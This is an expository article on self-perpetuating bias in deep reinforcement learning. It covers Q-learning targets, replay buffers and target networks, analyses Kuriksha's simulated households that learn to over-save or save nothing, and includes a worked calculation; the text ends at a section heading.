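# Self-Perpetuating Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning When a Policy Generates Its Own Training Data

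## How a learning agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a model economy. The agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result of its actions, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable weights, stores what the agent has learned.

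A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training examples, whereas most machine learning starts from examples that somebody else gathered. The agent's current behaviour determines which examples it gets, and this often helps it correct errors. An agent that overrates an action tends to take it, collects less reward than it estimated, and lowers the estimate, which is called corrective feedback. But an error can also lead the agent to gather experience that preserves the error or makes it worse. Such an error is a self-perpetuating bias. *An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) describes one in a simulated economy, where a household that expects to save a lot later learns to save more now.

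### One turn of the cycle

At each step the agent starts from a state s, which describes its current situation, such as the pixels on a game screen or a household's wealth and income. Its policy, the rule that maps states to actions and here usually a neural network, picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The learning algorithm uses the record (s, a, r, s′) to adjust the network's weights slightly. The updated policy picks slightly different actions, so the agent reaches different states and collects its next records from them.

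The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares a learning agent to a child on a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct handlebar angle. The child wobbles, falls, adjusts and tries again. One could add that a child who only rides slowly falls only at low speed, and so learns nothing about how a bicycle behaves at high speed.

Supervised learning has no such loop, because the network's predictions don't affect its training data. To teach a network to tell dogs from wolves, a programmer collects photographs labeled with the correct animal and trains the network to predict the labels. If the network calls a wolf a dog, the photograph stays in the training set with the label "wolf", so further training can correct the mistake.

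In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven video games, using data from the agent's own play. Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, whereas most methods for training deep networks assume independent examples. The mix of situations also shifts as the agent's play changes. They give the example of an agent that rates moving left as its best action. Its training examples come mostly from the left side of the screen until moving right becomes the best-rated action, and then they come mostly from the right. They warned that such "unwanted feedback loops" could leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make its weights diverge.

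Small changes in an agent's value estimates can abruptly change the data it collects. Many agents follow an ε-greedy rule, taking the best-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, tabulates the rule for two actions and ε = 0.1. With estimates of 4.90 and 5.10, the agent chooses the second action 95% of the time. If updates move each estimate by just 0.15, to 5.05 and 4.95, it chooses the first action 95% of the time instead.

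### Values and the one-step target

Reward arrives step by step, and the best action now may pay off only later. Bista's example is a drone that serves phone users from the air. It earns the most this minute by hovering over the crowd, but if its battery is low it should leave and recharge. For that reason the agent aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

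G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps after the next reward counts as 0.81.

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the discounted return that follows from taking action a in state s. An agent with good Q-values needs no separate policy because it can take the available action with the highest value, but it will choose actions the same way when its Q-values are bad.

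How does the agent improve such an estimate? It could play on to the end of the game, add up the rewards that really came in, and move Q(s, a) towards that sum. This is the Monte Carlo method. Its targets contain nothing but observed rewards, though they vary a good deal from one run to the next, and the agent must wait for the end before it learns anything. Q-learning, the method behind much of the work on deep reinforcement learning, waits a single step. It takes the one reward it has observed and fills in the rest of the future from its own table or network:

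y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and y is the target. The agent then moves its old estimate some way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [y − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. If s′ ends the game, there is no future reward to estimate, so the target is r.

Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains the learner's own estimate for the next state. In a small example from Murphy, an agent moves up or down a column of three cells and earns a reward of 1 only when it steps out of the bottom cell. All Q-values start at 0, and γ is 0.9. Because η is 1, each update sets the Q-value equal to its target.

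- In the first game the agent happens to leave through the bottom. The value of "down" in the bottom cell becomes 1.
- In the second game it steps down from the middle cell. It earns nothing for that step, but the cell below now has a value of 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- In the third game it steps down from the top cell, and the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

All three numbers are correct, and the agent found the last two without waiting for the game to finish. If a faulty update had left the bottom cell at 2, stepping down from the middle cell would give a target of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice the right answer, even though the agent observed its reward and did the sum correctly. Nothing in that record shows the error. The agent must first correct the bottom cell's value by stepping out from there and receiving 1, and only then can it correct the middle cell's. An agent that rarely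 reaches the bottom cell therefore keeps the error for a long time.

Q-learning with a table of values provably learns the correct values if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The ε-greedy rule includes random moves partly to meet this last condition. The proof no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. One set of weights then produces all the values, so an update to one state also changes others, including those inside the targets. Murphy describes this as the network "chasing its own tail", and it can make learning unstable.

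### Stored experience and delayed targets

Deep reinforcement learning relies on two devices to loosen the loop. One works on the data and the other on the target.

The replay buffer stores past records. At every update, the agent learns from a small random sample of them, instead of using each record once and discarding it. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots using a buffer with a fixed capacity that drops its oldest records when full. Random sampling breaks up runs of near-identical examples and lets the agent reuse each record many times. It also mixes the behaviour of many past policies, so a sudden preference for moving left no longer fills the whole training set with the left side of the screen.

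Data is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if an earlier policy or another agent's policy did. A replay buffer mostly holds off-policy data, which not every algorithm can use. Q-learning can, because its target uses the highest-rated next action regardless of what the old policy did next. It could also learn from the logs of a system that doesn't learn. Usually, though, every record in the buffer comes from the same agent at an earlier time, so all of them reflect any habit the agent has had from the start.

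The second device is the target network, a delayed copy of the network used only to compute targets. The network being trained, called the online network, chooses the actions and changes at every update, while the copy provides the Q-values in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). There are two ways to keep the copy roughly up to date.

Periodic copying leaves it untouched for a stretch and then overwrites it with the online weights, typically after a few episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task). The alternative is a slow average. Write θ for the online weights and θ̃ for those of the copy. After each update the copy moves a small fraction λ of the way:

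θ̃ ← (1 − λ)θ̃ + λθ

Kuriksha sets λ to 0.01. Murphy's notation puts the weight on the old copy, and the typical value given there is equivalent to λ = 0.001. If the online network moves and then stays fixed, a copy updated with λ = 0.01 covers half the distance to it in about 69 updates, and about 8% of the distance remains after 250.

If the value of the bottom cell in the column mistakenly jumps from 1 to 2, the next target for the middle cell is 1.8 when there is no target network. With periodic copying, the target stays at 0.9 until the next copy, then jumps to 1.8. With the slow average, it is 0.909 after one update and about 1.47 after a hundred, unless experience has corrected the online value in the meantime. Lillicrap and colleagues accepted that this delay slows correct changes to the copy as much as mistaken ones.

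### Three routes back into the next update

For a network, the Q-learning update takes this form:

change in weights = η × [y − Q(s, a)] × ∇Q(s, a)

The last factor, the gradient, measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. Some agents learn a policy directly and have a different error signal in the brackets, but the structure is the same. The current policy can affect it in three places, and Kuriksha's list of obstacles to learning includes all three.

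The policy determines which state-action pairs (s, a) appear in the training data. For example, a simulated household that always spends everything only has data on having no money, so it cannot learn from that data how to manage a fortune. Similarly, a commuter who always takes the motorway because they believe the back road is slow will not learn from their own drives if that belief is false.

The training target y contains the old estimate or the old policy. Kuriksha uses the term "self-perpetuating biases" specifically for this case, in which what the agent learned before an update affects the update itself. An error in the old estimate can carry over into the target, so comparing the two may not reveal it. A bootstrapped target also includes a reward from outside the agent, but when that reward is small relative to the estimated future return, most of the target is the agent's own estimate.

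Even when the records are informative and the target is correct, the weights can hardly change. In Kuriksha's model, this happens when the network outputs an impossible action, such as spending more money than the household has. The program replaces that action with the nearest permitted one. A slightly different output would be replaced with the same permitted action, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from the episode. A milder form of the problem affects households that consume a lot, because one more unit of spending matters so little to them that the error signal almost disappears.

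The routes can operate together. The household that spends everything lacks varied data and is also at a limit where the gradient vanishes. It is still useful to distinguish the routes, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. For example, updating the target network more slowly will not make the commuter try the back road.

Any of the routes can lead to a learning trap, which is a poor policy that the agent can escape only very slowly or not at all under its own learning rule.

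### Errors of other kinds

A self-perpetuating bias is a systematic error that changes the agent's data or targets so that later updates preserve or enlarge it. Many errors in reinforcement learning do not have this effect.

Some errors are just random noise, which shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose a back road takes twenty minutes on average but forty on the one day a commuter tries it. Ten more trips would bring the commuter's estimate close to twenty, but if that one day puts the commuter off the road, the error remains. Random error often starts a self-perpetuating bias in this way.

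A wrong reward is a different problem from a learning trap. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than win the match. The learning works, but the designer chose the wrong reward. Scoring the finished policy on the reward it trained on usually distinguishes the two problems, because the ball-touching agent scores very well while an agent in a learning trap scores badly. The test is less reliable when the agent's own outputs help to compute the reward, because a biased agent can then score highly for behaviour that matches its own biased outputs.

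Overfitting is the problem most similar to self-perpetuating bias. An overfitted network has learned the accidents of a limited sample along with its real patterns, so it does worse on examples it has not seen. An agent can overfit its replay buffer just as a classifier can overfit its training images. But the images do not depend on the classifier, so a fresh batch exposes the problem, and training on that batch reduces it. A biased agent collects fresh data with its biased policy, so the new data may not expose the problem. Records from a different policy may help if the problem is in the data, but they may not if it is in the training target, since the agent still uses its own estimate of future rewards to compute the target for each record.

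## Simulated households that learn to save too much or nothing

Kuriksha's simulated economy is useful for studying how such errors develop, because economists can compute the best saving rule for it. If a household settles on a very different rule, its learning went wrong. Some households in the study spend everything they have for decades, and others keep adding to wealth they never use.

### The saving problem

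The setting closely follows a standard 1994 model by the economist S. R. Aiyagari. Each household earns the market wage multiplied by its own productivity, which moves at random among 20 levels from one year to the next. Good years tend to follow good years, but the run can end at any time. The household cannot borrow, and its only protection against bad years is a safe asset that pays 3.29% interest. Each year it decides how much of its money to spend and save.

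Consuming an amount c gives a utility of −1/c. The marginal utility, or the benefit of one extra unit, is therefore 1/c², which falls to a quarter when consumption doubles. Households therefore do best with steady consumption. The discount factor β is 0.96. Since 0.96 × 1.0329 is about 0.99, interest does not quite offset this discounting, and a household with a guaranteed income would have no reason to build up wealth. A household with an uncertain income should hold a buffer, adding a little to its savings when they are low and slowly running them down when they are high.

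Each learning household has to learn how much to save, using a small neural network that takes its wealth and productivity and returns the amount to carry into next year. Before training, the network returns roughly the household's current wealth. This starting rule is close to the best one and would leave the distribution of wealth unchanged, so any extreme wealth that appears later comes from what the households learned. The program replaces negative savings with zero and lowers savings that would push consumption below the smallest possible labour income.

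Each simulated life lasts 100 years. For the first 20, a parent who follows the best rule makes the decisions, and the child's network trains on records of the parent's life. The child then inherits the parent's wealth and decides alone for the remaining 80. Every household therefore begins adulthood with a sensible rule and 20 years of data from a competent saver.

### How the Euler equation error moves saving

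To learn, a household takes a remembered year, with its wealth a, its productivity z and the productivity z′ that followed. It ignores what it really did that year and works out what it would consume under its current rule π, both then and in the year after:

c₁ = (1 + r)a + wz − π(a, z)

c₂ = (1 + r)π(a, z) + wz′ − ã

Here r is the interest rate, w is the wage, and ã is the amount the household would put aside in the second year. The target network supplies ã, and the household treats it as a fixed number. The update is then

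change in weights = η × [β(1 + r)u′(c₂) − u′(c₁)] × ∇π(a, z)

where u′ is the marginal utility. The expression in brackets is the Euler equation error. Saving one more unit costs the household u′(c₁) now and brings it 1 + r units next year, each worth βu′(c₂) from today's point of view. If the error is positive, the extra unit would have been worth saving, and the update raises saving in situations like that one. If the error is negative, the update lowers it.

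Suppose the household would consume 2 in the remembered year and 1 in the next under its current rule. The error is 0.99 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.74, so the household learns to save more. If it would instead consume 1 in the remembered year and 2 in the next, the error is 0.99 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so it learns to save less.

The household only compares pairs of neighbouring years, ten pairs at a time, 50 or 200 times a year. It doesn't need probabilities, solve an equation for its whole life, or estimate the long-run value of a choice. Because the economy never changes, a rule that would have worked well in the past should also work well in the future. The method's weakness is that ã comes from the household's own earlier rule. If ã is too high, next year looks poorer than it needs to be, so the household saves more now. Kuriksha calls this loop the over-saving chase.

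### Why the learning is fragile

Kuriksha lists six obstacles. One is that a network has many weights to adjust, but a household that makes 50 updates a year makes only 5,000 in its life. The other five make the updates less useful.

Wealth changes slowly, so the years in a household's memory resemble each other. To see how this affects learning, Kuriksha examined the households' rules at age 20. Until then, rational parents had made every decision, so the children's own mistakes could not have affected their wealth. Children of poorer parents had learned worse rules for high wealth than the other children had, and children of the richest parents had learned worse rules for low wealth. This comparison is some of the cleanest evidence in the study, since only luck decided which children grew up with rich parents. Mistakes were also larger at very high and very low productivity, which households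 rarely experience.

After age 20, a household that spends everything gradually replaces its parent's records with years of zero wealth. If its memory holds 50 years, the last of the parent's records drops out around age 70, leaving no examples of good saving in memory. A household with a 100-year memory keeps its parent's records for life. Memory size had only a moderate effect on the results, though, because the network's weights retain some of what was learned from records no longer in memory.

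Three obstacles remain: the target depends on the household's own rule, the gradient is zero when outputs are infeasible, and the error signal is weak when consumption is high. The last two are easiest to see in the lives of individual households.

### Two ways to get stuck

Kuriksha plots five of the tens of thousands of simulated households as examples. Agents 1, 2 and 3 learn well. Their Euler equation errors settle around zero, and their saving rates end up within about 5 to 15 percentage points of the best rates.

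Agent 4 has no savings for the last half of its life. At zero wealth its network returns a negative amount, which the program replaces with zero, so the gradient ∇π is zero. The error signal still works. If the agent's income drops from 2 to 1, it consumes 2 and then 1, and the bracket comes to 0.74, a strong push towards saving. But the update multiplies that push by the zero gradient, so more years at zero wealth cannot teach the agent to save.

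Kuriksha describes agent 4 as "permanently stuck", which may be slightly too strong for the whole group. Some of every household's training episodes come from outside its own life, and many of these describe a household with substantial wealth. The network's output may be feasible at that level of wealth, so the weights can still change, which could eventually raise the output at zero wealth too. This evidently did not happen in time for agent 4.

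Agent 5 has the opposite problem. Its savings grow steadily, far beyond what a rational household is likely to reach. Its outputs are feasible and its gradient is not zero. Kuriksha attributes the trap to the weak error signal at high consumption. A household that consumes 20 one year and 10 the next makes the same proportional mistake as one that goes from 2 to 1, but its error is 0.0074 instead of 0.74. The correction is in the right direction but a hundred times weaker. The household keeps saving, which raises its interest income and weakens the signal further.

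This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The households use Adam, a standard training method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients were tiny, Adam would largely cancel the effect. The effect may survive because outside episodes of poorer years keep the typical gradient large, so the rich household's own years have relatively little influence on training.

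The plot of agent 5's errors is also hard to interpret. It measures the error as a ratio, β(1 + r)u′(c₂)/u′(c₁) − 1, which does not shrink just because consumption is high in both years. A value close to zero means that, by the household's own calculation, consumption is well balanced between the two years. So agent 5 may be receiving a weak signal, or its calculation may detect little error in its plan. The second would be a fault in the learning target, which larger updates would not fix. Kuriksha names both weak updates and updates biased towards saving as possible causes of over-saving in general, but does not measure how much each contributes.

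Some over-savers may also have a zero gradient, like agent 4, but at the upper limit on savings. The program caps savings at 50, roughly twice the highest wealth seen among rational households. If the network outputs more than 50, the program replaces the output with 50, which makes the gradient zero.

### What happens to the whole population

Kuriksha simulated 10,000 to 30,000 households at a time, in two versions. "High rationality" households have a larger network, more updates, a longer memory and more outside experience than "low rationality" ones. The table compares both with households that follow the best rule from the start.

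| | Low rationality | High rationality | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the two hidden layers | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | – |
| Updates per year | 50 | 200 | – |
| Years in memory | 50 | 100 | – |
| Training episodes from outside | 25% | 50% | – |
| Households with almost no savings | 15.7% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Of these, share with almost no savings four years later | 84.5% | 52.6% | 32.1% |
| Welfare cost, as a share of consumption | 13.6% | 4.3% | 0 |
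| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.535 | 0.486 | 0.411 |
| Wealth held by the richest 1% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.9% |

"Almost no savings" means wealth below two months of labour income. Rational households sometimes fall below this level after a run of bad years, but they soon rebuild their buffer. Most low-rationality households with almost no savings are in agent 4's trap, which is why the figure after four years is high.

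The welfare cost is the percentage increase in consumption throughout adulthood that would make a learning household as well off, on average, as a rational one. A cost of 13.6% is large for households that know their own preferences, see their wealth and income exactly, and live in an economy that never changes.

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to 1, when one household has everything. The coefficient rises because the traps fill both ends of the distribution. Kuriksha suggests that such traps could help explain real wealth data, and the simulation matches those data in part. In a long-running survey of American families, 22.7% of households have almost no savings, and the low-rationality version closes about two thirds of the gap between the rational version and that figure. It closes about a third of the gap to the American Gini coefficient of 0.77, but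 only about 7% of the gap to the 30.9% of wealth that the richest 1% hold in the survey. Simulated households also stay in the save-nothing trap too long. Four years later, 84.5% of those without savings still have none, compared with 58.4% of American households.

A less obvious failure affects households in neither trap. Some never learn to respond to changes in their income, or respond only up to a certain level, and consume the whole of any raise. Many have hardly changed the rule they started with, which ignores income, because high productivity is rare and they see few examples that would teach them otherwise. As a result, predictable changes in income affect consumption much more than they should. An expected 10% rise in income goes with a 3.4% rise in consumption among low-rationality households and a 0.3% rise among rational ones.

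### Traps in the second generation

In the main simulations every parent is rational, and the mistakes their children make depend on the parents' wealth. Children of poorer parents are more likely to end up with extreme wealth, and children of richer parents are more likely to end up with none. Kuriksha links this to the children's early experience. A child of poor parents learns to handle small savings, and if good luck later makes it rich, its network has to extrapolate. As a result, inherited wealth matters very little by the end of life.

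This changes when the parents are learners too. Kuriksha simulated a second generation whose members train on the last 20 years of a learning parent's life and then inherit that parent's wealth. The children do not copy the parent's network. Even so, children of over-savers often over-save too, whereas a rational heir would start spending down the inheritance. These children have trained on an over-saver's records, and the inheritance immediately puts them at a level of consumption where corrections are weak.

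Low rationality considerably reduces mobility between generations. Among low-rationality households, a gap of 10 percentiles between two parents' incomes is associated with a gap of 3.7 percentiles between their children's, compared with 1.25 among rational households. An index of movement between fifths of the wealth distribution is 0.81 for rational households, 0.56 for low-rationality households and 0.89 for high-rationality households. High-rationality households are slightly more mobile than rational ones because they include almost no extreme over-savers, and their ordinary mistakes add noise that makes the starting point matter less.

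### Learning from other people's lives

The study's main remedy is to train each household partly on situations it has not experienced. In a quarter or half of the training episodes, the program invents a household with random wealth between 0 and 30, a random productivity, and a plausible productivity for the following year. The learner then calculates what its own rule would do in that situation. Kuriksha compares this to thinking about a friend's finances or wondering what one would do with a fortune. The learner doesn't need data on what the friend did, because it can compute the consequences from its own utility and budget.

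This directly addresses the problem of narrow data, because even a household with no savings now practises managing wealth. Its rule for rich years also affects its rule for poor ones, since a good decision today depends on sensible decisions next year. Kuriksha reports that learning is very likely to fail when experience covers too little of the range of possible situations, and that fewer households end up with degenerate rules as the outside share rises. But the study gives no results in which only this share varies. The two versions in the table also differ in network size, number of updates and memory, so these differences may also have contributed to the fall in households without savings from 15.7% to 7.2%.

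In an appendix, several agents train only on outside episodes, with 10,000 updates a year, or a million in a lifetime. By the end of their lives, the five that Kuriksha plots have rules that nearly match the best one. This is good evidence that the update rule has no built-in tendency towards saving too much or too little. The agents still use their own planned saving to compute the target, so that dependence alone need not ruin the learning when the data are broad enough. It is harder to tell how much the outside episodes helped, because these agents also have four hidden layers, a tenth of the learning rate, and 200 times as many updates as the low-rationality households.

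Even within the model, outside experience is a limited remedy. It changes which situations the household considers, but ã still comes from the household's own rule. The outside examples also stop at a wealth of 30, while savings can reach 50, so the richest over-savers get none from their own range. The program draws these examples from the true income process, which makes them a more reliable sample than real friends and thought experiments would provide.

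### How far the results reach

The study does not establish how much the target network helps. Kuriksha writes that this slowly updated copy "dramatically mitigates" the over-saving chase. The argument is sensible, and earlier work in deep reinforcement learning supports it, but no reported run removes the target network or changes its speed. Both versions use the same λ. The high-rationality households make four times as many updates a year, so their copy catches up four times as fast in calendar time. However, the versions also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that speed. The simulations do show that over-savers still appear when a target network is in place.

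The model fixes the interest rate and the wage at the levels that would hold if everyone were rational. In a full economy, widespread over-saving would add to the capital stock and push the interest rate down. A lower rate makes saving less attractive and reduces the Euler equation error, so it would curb the over-saving. Fixing the rate removes this check, whereas the savings cap limits over-saving by cutting off the largest fortunes. The inequality figures depend on where the cap is set.

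These households are also given more information than most reinforcement learning agents. They have exact descriptions of how much they like consumption and how saving turns into wealth, and they can calculate an error for any hypothetical situation. An agent that learns a video game has to discover all of this from play. Ignorance of the reward therefore cannot explain the traps, which may well take a different form in agents that have to learn the reward.

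Kuriksha's study circulated as a preprint and a University of Pennsylvania working paper, and IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists no journal version. The study's exact percentages are specific to one model and one set of modeling choices. The reasoning about zero gradients is more reliable because anyone can check it from the update rule.

### Other households that learn to save

Two other projects from the same period used actor-critic methods to teach simulated households to save. These methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the discounted return that follows.

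In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) simulated a single household that starts with even less information. It does not know its own utility function and has to discover what it likes by trying things out. It adds random noise to its decisions to keep exploring, and Shi compared households with low, medium and high noise. After a permanent change in the economy that made good and bad years last longer, the low-noise household consumed almost everything it had and the high-noise household invested almost everything. The medium-noise household had the highest utility, and in a separate comparison its decision rule came close to the exact solution.

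The two extreme households resemble agents 4 and 5, but the similarity may be superficial. Shi attributes the extremes to too little and too much exploration, with the household that invests too much exploring the most of the three. Agent 5, however, follows its learned rule without added noise. A self-reinforcing error in the critic is also possible, because the algorithm as written has no target network. The experiments do not test for such an error, and they show only one household at each noise level.

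*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025, revised from a 2021 version) simulates a household that learns how much to consume, save and work in an economy with a central bank and a government. The household reached the rational solution after about 750,000 learning steps, then moved away from it. When training was extended to 10 million steps, the household moved in long cycles around the solution, even though it used a target network throughout. Increasing its memory from 25,000 steps to a million made no real difference, so forgetting the solution was not the cause of the drift.

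The drift was small because the household in these runs could only choose actions within about 1% of the solution, and the unconstrained result comes from a single random starting point. Still, the drift shows that reaching a good policy and staying there are separate problems. Chen and colleagues dealt with it by stopping the learning once an action came within 0.01% of its correct value, but a household that had to find the solution for itself would not know when to stop.

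Kuriksha objected to the early versions of both projects because no person has hundreds of thousands of years to learn. Chen and colleagues answer that members of a society might share their experience, so each would need to live through only a small part of it. They leave open how the sharing would work and note that social learning does not always converge.

Later studies show that learning households can avoid traps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested the actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues on a textbook saving problem with one household. Over ten training runs, the method earned an average return of 45.17, against 45.86 for the exact solution. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put many learning households into one economy, where each chooses how much to work and what fraction of its wealth to consume. That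 fraction always stays between 1% and 99%, so no household can plan to spend more than it has. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a run with 529 households reproduced the wealth distribution of a standard model. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2025) studied households that learn an estimate of future value instead of only a saving rule.

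Errors in estimated values explain the behaviour of Kaplowitz's households better than that of Kuriksha's, although the survey groups the two together and attributes both to such errors. Kuriksha's households never estimate a value, and the only guess about the future in their learning target is the amount they plan to save next year.

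## How an over-saving policy hides its own error: a worked calculation

In the over-saving case, a high ã, the amount a household plans to save next year, leads the household to save more now. Kuriksha argues, without a calculation, that "a biased policy can become even more biased after the learning step".

But over-saving also makes the household richer next year, which is a reason to save less. The verbal argument alone is not enough to tell which effect is stronger, so the calculation below compares them in a model simple enough to solve by hand. It is an original illustration and does not come from Kuriksha's study.

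### A household without risk

Suppose a household earns the same labour income y every year and its savings earn a gross return R = 1 + r. Suppose also that βR = 1, so interest exactly offsets the household's impatience and its best plan is to consume the same amount every year. If it has wealth a, it does this by consuming its labour income plus the interest, y + ra, and carrying a into the next year.

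When βR = 1, the Euler equation error is u′(c₂) − u′(c₁), where c₁ is consumption this year and c₂ is planned consumption next year. The household therefore learns to save less if c₂ is above c₁, and more if c₂ is below c₁. Training can correct a bias only through the gap c₂ − c₁. The calculation uses Kuriksha's interest rate, r = 0.0329.

### The same extra amount every year

Let the household save a fixed amount b too much, so that its policy is a′ = a + b. This year it consumes

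c₁ = Ra + y − (a + b) = y + ra − b

It enters next year with a + b. If it then switched to the best policy, it would keep its wealth at that level. If it computes ã with its own biased policy, it plans to raise its wealth again, to a + 2b. The two calculations give different signals:

- with a correct continuation, c₂ = y + ra + rb, so c₂ − c₁ = Rb
- with the biased continuation, c₂ = y + ra + rb − b, so c₂ − c₁ = rb

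In the first calculation, the household goes without b this year and gets it back next year with interest, so over-saving is easy to see. In the second, it goes without b in both years, so consumption looks almost equally low in both and differs only by the interest on b. This leaves r/R, or 3.2%, of the full signal.

A household with wealth of 10, labour income of 1 and b = 0.1 consumes 1.229, whereas the best policy would have it consume 1.329 every year. If it switched to the best policy next year, it would then consume 1.332, and the Euler equation error would be −0.099, large enough to show clearly that it should save less. If it keeps following its own policy, it consumes 1.232 next year and the error is only −0.0035.

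The household's own plan hides most of the error, but the small signal that remains is still in the right direction. A fixed bias therefore shrinks slowly, and Kuriksha's warning that the bias can grow does not apply to it.

A target network changes the calculation a little. If the delayed copy over-saves by b̃, then c₂ − c₁ = Rb − b̃, which is zero when b = b̃/R. So a copy with a bias of 0.1 pulls the online network to a bias of 0.0968 rather than zero.

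### Saving that grows with wealth

The result changes when the bias is proportional to wealth. Let the policy be a′ = (1 + g)a, so that wealth grows at the rate g, and let the copy use the rate g̃. Then

c₁ = y + (r − g)a

c₂ = y + (1 + g)(r − g̃)a

c₂ − c₁ = [g(R − g̃) − g̃]a

With a correct continuation, g̃ is 0 and the signal is gRa. Without a target network, g̃ equals g and the signal is g(r − g)a. At g = 0.02, this is about 1.2% of gRa. The signal is zero at g = r and negative above it, so a household that already saves far too much learns to save even more.

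The sign changes at g = r because of where the savings come from. A household with g = r saves all of its capital income and consumes its labour income. Above r, it also saves (g − r)a out of its labour income, and this amount grows with its wealth, so its planned consumption falls each year. At g = 0.05, the household with wealth of 10 consumes 0.829 this year and plans to consume 0.820 next year. Because consumption will be lower next year under this plan, a household that takes the plan as given should save more for that year, and it could discover the mistake only by changing the plan itself.

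If g is negative, the household runs down its wealth, but this does not reinforce itself as over-saving does. The term g(r − g)a is also negative, so the household learns to save more. Households can still get stuck with no savings, but that happens because the gradient is zero at the borrowing limit.

With a target network, the online network is at rest when the gap is zero:

g = g̃/(R − g̃)

| Rate in the delayed copy | Rate to which it pulls the online network |
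|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00978 |
| 0.02 | 0.01975 |
| 0.0329 | 0.0329 |
| 0.04 | 0.04029 |
| 0.05 | 0.05087 |

The rule has two fixed points, 0 and r. Near 0 its slope is 1/R, so a small bias shrinks by about 3% each time the online network settles and the copy fully matches it. Near r the slope is R, so the distance from r grows by about 3% each time. Since 0 is stable and r is unstable, r is the threshold between a bias that fades and one that grows.

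### What the delayed copy does to a bias

A target network helps most when the online network goes wrong for a short time. Suppose a few unlucky updates push the online network to g = 0.05 while the copy is still at 0.01. The copy supplies a moderate ã, so next year looks much richer than this year, and the resulting signal of +0.041a moves the online network back towards 0.0098. Without a copy, the signal would be −0.00086a and g would drift upwards. The delay in updating the copy therefore reverses the direction of learning and makes the signal nearly fifty times as strong.

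This protection is temporary. With λ = 0.01, a low-rationality household's copy retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its old weights after a year of 50 updates, while a high-rationality household's copy retains 13% after 200. If the online network stayed at 0.05, a copy that began at 0.01 would pass the threshold after about 85 updates, and from then on it would also pull the household towards ever higher saving. That would take 1.7 years for a low-rationality household and five months for a high-rationality one. This estimate treats g as if it averaged in the same way as the weights, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

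The delay does not help detect a bias that is already in the copy. If both networks are at 0.02, the copy supplies the same excessive ã as the online network would. The bias can fade only as fast as the copy moves. Even if the online network jumped at once to the rate the copy implies, cutting g from 2% to 1% would take about 3,900 updates, or 78 of the household's 80 adult years at 50 updates a year.

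Above the threshold, g also rises slowly, taking about 2,000 updates under the same assumption to go from 4% to 5%, or 39 years for a low-rationality household. But wealth can become extreme even if the policy gets no worse, since at a constant 4%, wealth grows more than tenfold in 60 years. In Kuriksha's simulations, the chase may therefore matter more for stopping households from unlearning over-saving than for creating it.

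A slower copy would protect against longer excursions but would also preserve an inherited bias for longer. In the extreme case Kuriksha considers, ã is fixed at the amount the household actually saved in the remembered year. Learning would then be very inefficient, because a record from a period of bad saving would distort every update that used it until it dropped out of memory.

### Wealth that the household never spends

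When g = r, the household consumes y every year and its Euler equation error is zero. The policy is still bad, because with wealth of 10 and labour income of 1, the household consumes 1 when it could consume 1.329 forever.

The Euler equation only compares neighbouring years. It cannot detect a household that postpones spending every year and never gets round to it. Economists rule out such plans with a second requirement, the transversality condition. For this household it is

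βᵗu′(cₜ)aₜ → 0 as t grows

The expression is the value today of the wealth held in year t. If it does not go to zero, the household holds something valuable that it will never use. Under the best policy, wealth stays constant while βᵗ shrinks, so the condition holds. At g = r, wealth grows by a factor of R each year and βᵗ shrinks by the same factor, so the expression stays at u′(y)a₀ forever, where a₀ is initial wealth. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2025) states the general result for saving problems that a policy is optimal if it satisfies both the Euler equation and the transversality condition.

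Many other bad policies pass the first test. A household that saves Ra − k consumes y + k at every level of wealth, so its Euler equation error is zero for any k it can afford. *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics* (Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about economic models in general: without a condition on the distant future, their equations have a continuum of solutions.

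Kuriksha's learning rule contains no such condition, which could explain why agent 5 has relative Euler errors close to zero while its wealth keeps rising.

The cap on savings partly makes up for the missing condition. A household with wealth of 47, labour income of 1 and g = 0.04 consumes 0.67 this year. Next year its policy would take it past the cap of 50, so the program lowers ã to 50 and planned consumption jumps to 1.49. This jump gives the household a strong signal to save less. However, a household gets this signal only once it is extremely rich, near the cap and beyond the range of the outside examples.

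### Whether networks choose the right path unaided

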